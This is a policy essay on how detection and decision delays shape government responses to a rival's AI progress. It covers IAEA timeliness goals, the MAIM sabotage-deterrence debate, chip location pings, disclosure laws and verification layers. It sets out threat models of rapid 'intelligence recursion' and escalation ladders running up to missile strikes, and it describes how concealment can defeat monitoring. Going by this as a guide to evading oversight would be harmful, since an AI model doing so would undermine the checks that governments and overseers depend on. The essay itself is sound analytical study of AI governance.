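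Now suppose news can take up to five months to arrive. Fudenberg and his colleagues divide the months into six "threads". January and July belong to one thread, February and August to the next, and so on. In July, each government responds only to what happened in January and in earlier months of the same thread, all of which both sides have seen by then. Each thread works like a game without a lag in which the players meet twice a year. Cooperation then requires δ^6 to be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.89.

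This condition is easy to meet. It requires a government to value a payoff a year from now at a quarter of the same payoff today, and most governments are surely more patient than that. In this model, a lag of a few months is therefore not a major obstacle.

The proof is harder if the lag has no upper limit. Fudenberg and colleagues then have to assume that the chance of a signal never arriving is small. For two players who don't communicate, the proof also requires the signals that do arrive to be almost perfectly accurate. If the signals are less accurate, the players must be able to exchange messages quickly, and a player who has received no signal must have good reason to think that another player has received one.

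AI fits these requirements badly. A rival that conceals its work makes some signals disappear for good. In the model, each signal also has a timestamp showing which period it refers to, but a newly released AI system doesn't show when its developer finished it. The model's lags are random and don't depend on what the players do, whereas a government that cheats would try to lengthen them.

The most doubtful assumption is that the game continues. δ can also include the chance that there will be a next month in which to punish the cheater. If six months of undetected racing could win the competition outright, the threat of later punishment no longer deters cheating, and the outcome again depends on the timing condition. The theorem also shows only that cooperation is possible. In this example, two governments that each expect the other to race have no reason to stop.

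### How fast do nuclear inspectors aim to be?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has a written target for how quickly it should detect cheating. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, that target roughly matches the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn stolen nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb.

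| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The glossary also sets accuracy targets. When inspectors check a facility's accounts, they plan for a detection probability of 90 or 20 percent, depending on the case, and usually accept a false alarm probability of at most 5 percent. The glossary also specifies how much missing material the agency looks for, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the conversion times but describes a newer approach, in which the agency sets performance targets for each state separately. An AI agreement would need comparable numbers, and nobody has agreed on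 any.

Even if met, the one-month goal for the most dangerous materials would fail the timing condition. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that a month is longer than the conversion time, which is estimated at 7 to 10 days. He thinks this estimate is realistic because in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that a month is too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff would not even have time to write a report for its governing board and have the board inform the UN Security Council. In practice, he adds, inspections were less frequent than the goals required because the agency lacked money and member states resisted.

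The goals cover only the observation lag, so a state could finish the parts of a bomb before anyone had decided what to do. It would still need to assemble the weapon, which the conversion time doesn't include. Inspections are also meant to deter, and a state may decide not to cheat if it expects to be caught soon afterwards. Late detection deters less, however, if a finished bomb protects its owner from punishment.

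Iran shows how far inspections can fall short of the goals. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities. A year later the agency reported that it could not give the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). Some of that uranium was enriched to 60 percent, so the one-month goal applies to it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites by November 13, 2026, almost 17 months after the bombing. They also had not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared to them in 2025.

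Deciding was also slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, 2025, but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026, almost 15 months later (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). It was the first such referral in 20 years. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, to leave room for negotiation. Israel attacked the day after the finding, using plans it had prepared long before. A single government that is ready to use force can respond much faster than a board of 35 countries.

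AI's equivalent of conversion time would be the time from getting chips to finishing a dangerous model. xAI took about six months to go from getting chips to finishing Grok 3. At that pace, inspectors would have to find a diverted cluster in well under six months to leave time for a response, but most large smuggling cases took ten months or more to become public.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the most prominent plan that depends on recognizing a rival's progress in time. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The paper argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival build superintelligence alone, for fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of the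 system and cause a disaster. If every government knows its project would be sabotaged, none should try to build superintelligence alone.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which each side threatened to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, so a late response would fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures. It begins with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, they recommend that governments explain the ladder to each other in advance, build data centers far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

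*Superintelligence Strategy* gives "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, as its main example of a project worth stopping. In its scenario, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress were only ten times as fast as before, a decade of development would fit into a year.

### Can anyone see it in time?

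Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals can't observe each other well enough for such a strategy to work. Governments can track chips and data centers, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much. Progress may come in bursts too short for anyone to detect and respond to. At least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models, often at several sites, and a rival government would have to watch them all. Spying on them could cause a crisis, because the same spies could steal the research.

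Arnold worries about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new type of model and do nothing. If each side also fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to strike first.

One of his examples is DeepSeek's R1, which observers could have predicted from public papers. His argument still holds after this correction, because a government that misreads public papers might also misread secret reports.

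David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, so it does not object to the aim of stopping dangerous projects. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three concern red lines, which are triggers that the rival knows about. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line, the other side must be able to see when that happens, and both must understand where the line is.

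Abecassis finds that fully automated AI research fails as a red line. It is about the last point at which anyone could react, so it leaves almost no margin for delay. No clear moment marks the crossing either, because AI systems take over research gradually and each step looks much like the one before. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance.

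He also points out that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a government needs information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

The timing could be tight. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a recursion would produce a decisive advantage in six months, and that a government with a prepared sabotage plan needs one month to decide and one to act. The government would then have time for four monthly readings before it had to decide.

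| Rule for acting | Chance of an alarm in time | The same, if concealment halves the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One positive reading | more than 99% | 87% |
| Two in a row | 90% | 35% |
| Three in a row | 61% | 10% |

Against a rival that hides its work, only the first rule gives a good chance of acting in time, but it produces a false alarm about every ten months. Acting on a false alarm would mean sabotaging a nuclear power's AI industry for no reason. If the recursion took two years, a government would have 22 readings instead of four and could be much more careful. Much of the debate therefore depends on how long a recursion would take.

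### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. They are probably right if it takes years, but the table suggests that a few months would be too short unless governments can get much better readings than the ones assumed here. Arnold mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an even faster takeoff, within minutes, hours or days, in which no human decision would come in time.

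They also say that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because a frightened government that can't see what its rival is doing may attack. They think an agreed ladder and inspections make such an attack less likely. This is a good answer if governments would resort to sabotage even without MAIM. If they would otherwise only compete harder, then under a doctrine of sabotage, a mistake that would have wasted money could instead start a war. Nobody can settle this from experience, because no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project.

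Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. A state could also use a first, limited act of sabotage to warn its rival that it has gone too far.

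The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Rivals may have had other reasons to leave it alone. More importantly, everyone would notice a national blackout within minutes, even if the threshold for retaliation were vague, whereas an intelligence recursion could be hard to define and to see. Uncertainty about whether the event has happened weakens deterrence, even though ambiguity about the response may well strengthen it.

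But a rival might give up a project even if it thought sabotage was likely rather than certain. How likely it has to be depends on the stakes. If the rival values success as much as it fears losing the project, a 50 percent chance of sabotage is enough. If it values success ten times as much as it fears that loss, the chance has to exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent. Since Hendrycks and colleagues describe the prize as lasting dominance over every other country, the required chance is probably high.

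Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Abecassis notes that developers can restore the last saved version of a model after an attack on its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the two sides regularly sabotaged each other and slowed progress without halting it, though he acknowledges that war games are weak evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a rival is already useful, and that the rival would need to spend time and money to protect its data centers from attack.

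MAIM's supporters compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison partly supports them, because the bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. But afterwards inspectors lost track of the uranium. An attack on an AI project could similarly end any access the attacker had and make it harder to tell whether the project had resumed elsewhere.

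### Earlier red lines

Abecassis would move the red line to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Governments can see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja don't reject the idea, and argue that the inspections proposed under MAIM would help governments commit to earlier red lines if a recursion proved too late a signal.

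An earlier red line makes the timing condition easier to meet but false alarms more common, because most large data centers have ordinary purposes. Cleared land, as at Horinger, gives early warning but doesn't show what the site is for. Abecassis accepts that if the red line is a concentration of chips, governments would have to forbid most of the development that leads to advanced AI and would lose some of its benefits. Such a ban would produce fewer false alarms, since the data center itself would be the violation. But it would be much harder to agree on than a ban on recursion alone, because the United States and China would both have to give up projects on which their companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

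In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates how likely MAIM is to happen. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, and raising each by ten percentage points would bring the result to 39 percent.

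Delaney expects that China would probably notice an American takeoff in time, because progress has been fairly steady and American laboratories are not secure enough to keep spies out. He adds that if the takeoff is slow enough, China may be able to keep up by copying or stealing models, in which case the United States would never gain a decisive advantage and sabotage would be unnecessary. MAIM therefore matters most at intermediate speeds, when a takeoff is slow enough to detect and respond to but fast enough to be worth stopping.

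## What can shorten the delay, or make a strategy tolerate it?

A government probably has to both try to learn of a rival's progress sooner and change its strategy so that late news does less harm. In the example of the shrinking eight-month lead, Washington had 12 months to respond, but deciding on a response and carrying it out took all 12, so even instant detection would only just have saved the plan.

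### Faster tests of foreign models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and asked the intelligence agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Outsiders can judge only the published part of this work, which has been slow. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counted three Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all published weeks or months after the models came out. By August, CNAS (2026) counted five reports since January 2025.

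*Red Lines* proposes that the department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, including upgrades such as DeepSeek's revision of R1. US agencies, and allies where appropriate, would get classified results within 96 hours. CNAS wants Congress to provide at least $10 million to $20 million a year for this, which is little compared with the cost of almost any response.

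CNAS thinks CAISI could meet the three-day deadline if its superiors ordered it to, but nobody has tried. CAISI took 31 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, and the easiest days to save would be the nine between completing the assessment and publishing it. The preliminary results on Kimi K3 took a week and covered only some hacking tests, so a three-day assessment would probably contain even less. *Red Lines* argues that it would still be better than nothing, because American companies and researchers otherwise adopt these models without any independent assessment.

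But the 72 hours start at the release. If a Chinese company has held a model for four months before releasing it, publishing the assessment after three days instead of 31 shortens the total delay from about five months to about four. CNAS also proposes classified testing at the national laboratories, which could cover abilities too dangerous to test openly, but that testing would start just as late.

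### Chips that report where they are

Most large smuggling cases took ten months or more to discover, and location checks could shorten that delay. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond the round trip takes. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Smugglers can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but they can't make it look closer unless they steal its secret key and have a machine near the server answer for it.

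CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that such checks are feasible at a "non-trivial cost". Its researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and in every one, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did, as Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* These results come from a model because no large compulsory system exists yet. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

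Pings would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme harder, because the non-working replica servers could not have answered. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Pings can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is renting a chip. They also reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored, according to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. US authorities have partly addressed that gap by secretly putting tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). None of these methods would help with chips made in China.

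On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to use its location tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. If these are mostly chips like those in Abilene, they equal roughly 250,000 H100e, or about 1 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's newer chips and not on the H100.

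The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reported that the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defense bill. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the final defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico. None of these measures was law at that point.

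The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, though he has nothing from them in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

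The bill may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it accept periodic audits instead of pings. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, because smugglers who know when the auditors are coming have time to move chips or set up replicas.

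### What American developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

SB 53 also requires a company's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The company must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. New York modeled its final RAISE Act on SB 53, and the provisions on internal use are similar.

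Neither law requires a company to announce that it has finished a new internal model. The summaries go to state agencies and are confidential, so they may not reach the federal officials who compare the two countries. Compliance costs a large developer little, but the laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reveal internal models sooner.

These laws help Beijing observe its rival more than they help Washington. Chinese analysts can read the published frameworks, but no law gives American analysts similar documents from Chinese companies. SB 53 limits what is disclosed by letting companies remove trade secrets and details that would harm national security. Public assessments of Chinese models have a similar drawback. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department standardize its tests and announce in advance which developers it will evaluate, but this would also help those developers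 prepare.

### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Employees can reveal a secret program that no instrument would detect, as Pasechnik's defection showed. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report export control violations, including smuggling (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* has the official summary). The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), but it still needed the House's approval.

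Such programs need little preparation, but they mostly reach people whom American law can protect. A Chinese engineer who told the US government about a secret model would risk prosecution for spying. The programs are therefore more likely to shorten the observation lag for smuggling than for Chinese models.

Governments could learn more if they agreed to inspect each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification.

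| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | records of what each chip has computed | unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | data that don't match the declared work | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | computing that the declared work doesn't explain | unsolved technical problems |
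| Whistleblower programs | violations that employees know about | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with employees | contradictions between accounts | people may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | anything that spying or intercepted messages reveal | hard for third parties to check |

For example, if a data center's power use implies 100 units of computing and its owner has declared only 80, inspectors can ask about the other 20.

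Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent and say that a full version of any one of them could verify compliance. But they expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The last three are closer to ready, though their effectiveness is unclear. The system is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would miss experiments on a single server. Because inspections could leak models and code to the rival, Baker and colleagues want the checks to protect confidential data.

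David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he is not an expert, but his view fits Baker and colleagues' assessment. Shutting down data centers to get an earlier warning would be very expensive.

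### Preparing the response

Better monitoring shortens only the observation lag. A government can shorten the response time by preparing early, for example by drafting a rule, negotiating with allies or buying equipment. Suppose this preparation cuts the time needed to carry out the response in the earlier example from nine months to four.

| Change | Total delay | Trigger needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | lead of 10.5 months |
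| Assessments published after 3 days instead of 31 | 16.1 months | lead of 10 months |
| Response prepared in advance | 12 months | lead of 8 months |
| Both | 11.1 months | lead of 7.5 months |

With preparation, the original trigger of eight months works. The numbers are invented, and some responses can't be prepared so thoroughly, but the example shows why a government shouldn't put all its effort into getting news sooner. Preparation takes staff time and money even if the government never needs the response.

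Some measures don't need a trigger because they are useful whatever the rival does. The United States has good reason to fix software flaws and protect its models from theft even if China is a year behind, since criminals can exploit the same weaknesses. The main cost is that the money can't be spent on something else.

For measures that do need a trigger, planners can use a leading indicator. Cleared land, for instance, can give more than a year's warning of a data center, but the site's purpose is ambiguous at that stage.

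CNAS also suggests measuring what Chinese models can do instead of how far behind they are. A trigger might then be a model that can carry out a cyberattack without human help. Such a trigger stays the same when American models improve, and planners can apply it without knowing when American companies finished their models. *Red Lines* admits that current benchmarks don't fully support this approach.

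### Combining signs

A government can also act when either of two signs appears, since one may reveal what the other misses. Suppose each sign misses 40 percent of important events. If they fail independently, both miss the same event only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time. But if the same concealment hides both signs, the pair still misses 40 percent.

Real cases probably lie in between. If the rival hides 20 percent of events from both signs, and each sign misses a quarter of the rest by chance, each still misses 40 percent overall. Together they miss

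0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 25 percent

Benchmark scores and release dates are a poor combination, because withholding a model defeats both. Satellite images and whistleblowers are a better one, since hiding chips under a roof doesn't stop an employee from talking. Among the six layers of inspection, network taps and power meters are also a poor combination, because both have to be installed at a known data center and would miss a hidden one.

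Combining signs this way also increases false alarms. If each sign is wrongly positive 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a government that acts on either sign has a 19 percent chance of a false alarm at each reading. Requiring both signs to be positive would cut that chance to 1 percent, but the government would then miss 64 percent of real events.

### Margins for unseen progress

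A government that can't see part of a rival's progress can add a safety margin to what it does see. In the earlier example, release delays were unknown but ranged from one to five months, so a public gap of six months could mean a true gap of only two. A cautious planner would have to subtract four months from the public gap.

Washington can reduce that margin by asking American companies when they finished their models. If the companies had held the relevant models for four months before release, a public gap of six months would mean a true gap of between five and nine. The cautious planner would then subtract only one month from the public gap. Confidential reporting of completion dates to the federal government would be enough, and it would reveal less to Beijing than public reporting.

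The margin has to be much larger for smuggled chips, because the detection rate is unknown. In Tavenner's interview, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise gives 50 and 90 percent as examples of how much smuggling may be hidden, which would make the true total two or ten times the known amount. A government that plans for the worst case may spend heavily on a threat that doesn't exist.

### Acting by a fixed date unless reassured

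A government could set a date on which it will act unless it gets convincing good news, instead of using an ordinary trigger and waiting for bad news. A rival then can't delay the response by hiding its progress.

Suppose a lead of ten months is expected to shrink by half a month each month, and the response has to take effect before the lead falls to two months. That leaves 16 months. If deciding on the response and carrying it out take 12 months, the government has to start within four months unless it learns by then that the lead is shrinking more slowly.

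Whether to act without news depends on the costs. If *p* is the chance that a hidden threat exists, acting makes sense when

*p* × cost of being unprepared > cost of acting

This assumes that the response would fully prevent the harm. Suppose the harm from being unprepared is ten times the cost of acting, so the government should act if *p* is above 10 percent. In the earlier calculation, an analyst who started with a 20 percent suspicion of a covert project was still at 17 percent after two quiet years if monitoring was poor, but at 6 percent if it was good. The government should therefore act if monitoring was poor but can wait if it was good, which makes better monitoring useful here even when it finds nothing.

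The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar default. If a party to the deal formally complained that Iran was violating it, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The default was much faster than the IAEA board's referral, but it did not ensure that every country would enforce the sanctions, which Russia and China refused to recognize.

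A default also gives the rival a reason to offer reassurance, perhaps by letting inspectors in. But the rival may fake that reassurance, and if the date is announced, it will know how long it has to prepare.

### False alarms and provocation

All these ways of tolerating late news, except preparation and the measures that need no trigger, make a government more likely to act when its rival has done nothing. The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s illustrates this risk.

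Monitoring can also provoke a rival. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the American tracking legislation appears to have added to Chinese officials' doubts about the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no hidden "kill switches" or back doors. If these doubts lead Chinese companies to switch to Huawei's chips, location checks will cover less of China's computing capacity.

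Chinese readers also notice American proposals. In September 2026, less than three months after CNAS published *Red Lines*, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) translated much of the report. In the introduction, the editor called it a product of confrontational thinking and said such warnings ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. This is one editor's reaction, not the government's, but officials in Beijing may well see American preparations the same way.

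One option is to match each response to the strength of the evidence. In the earlier example of monthly readings, a government could start preparing at the first positive reading and impose the measure only when Page's running score reaches its threshold. Preparation would then start more than two and a half months sooner on average, and most false alarms would take up only some staff time.

Waiting can also provoke a rival, because it can rule out slower, milder responses. A government that learns of a threat a year ahead can improve its defenses or negotiate. If it has only a few weeks, sabotage may be the only option fast enough to work. An early, mild response may therefore be less dangerous than a late, drastic one, provided the rival can tell that it is mild.

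These replies work best for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. They are weaker for export controls, because a rival that has built its own chip industry in response won't dismantle it when the controls end. They fail almost entirely for sabotage, because a government can't undo an attack on a nuclear power after learning that the alarm was false.
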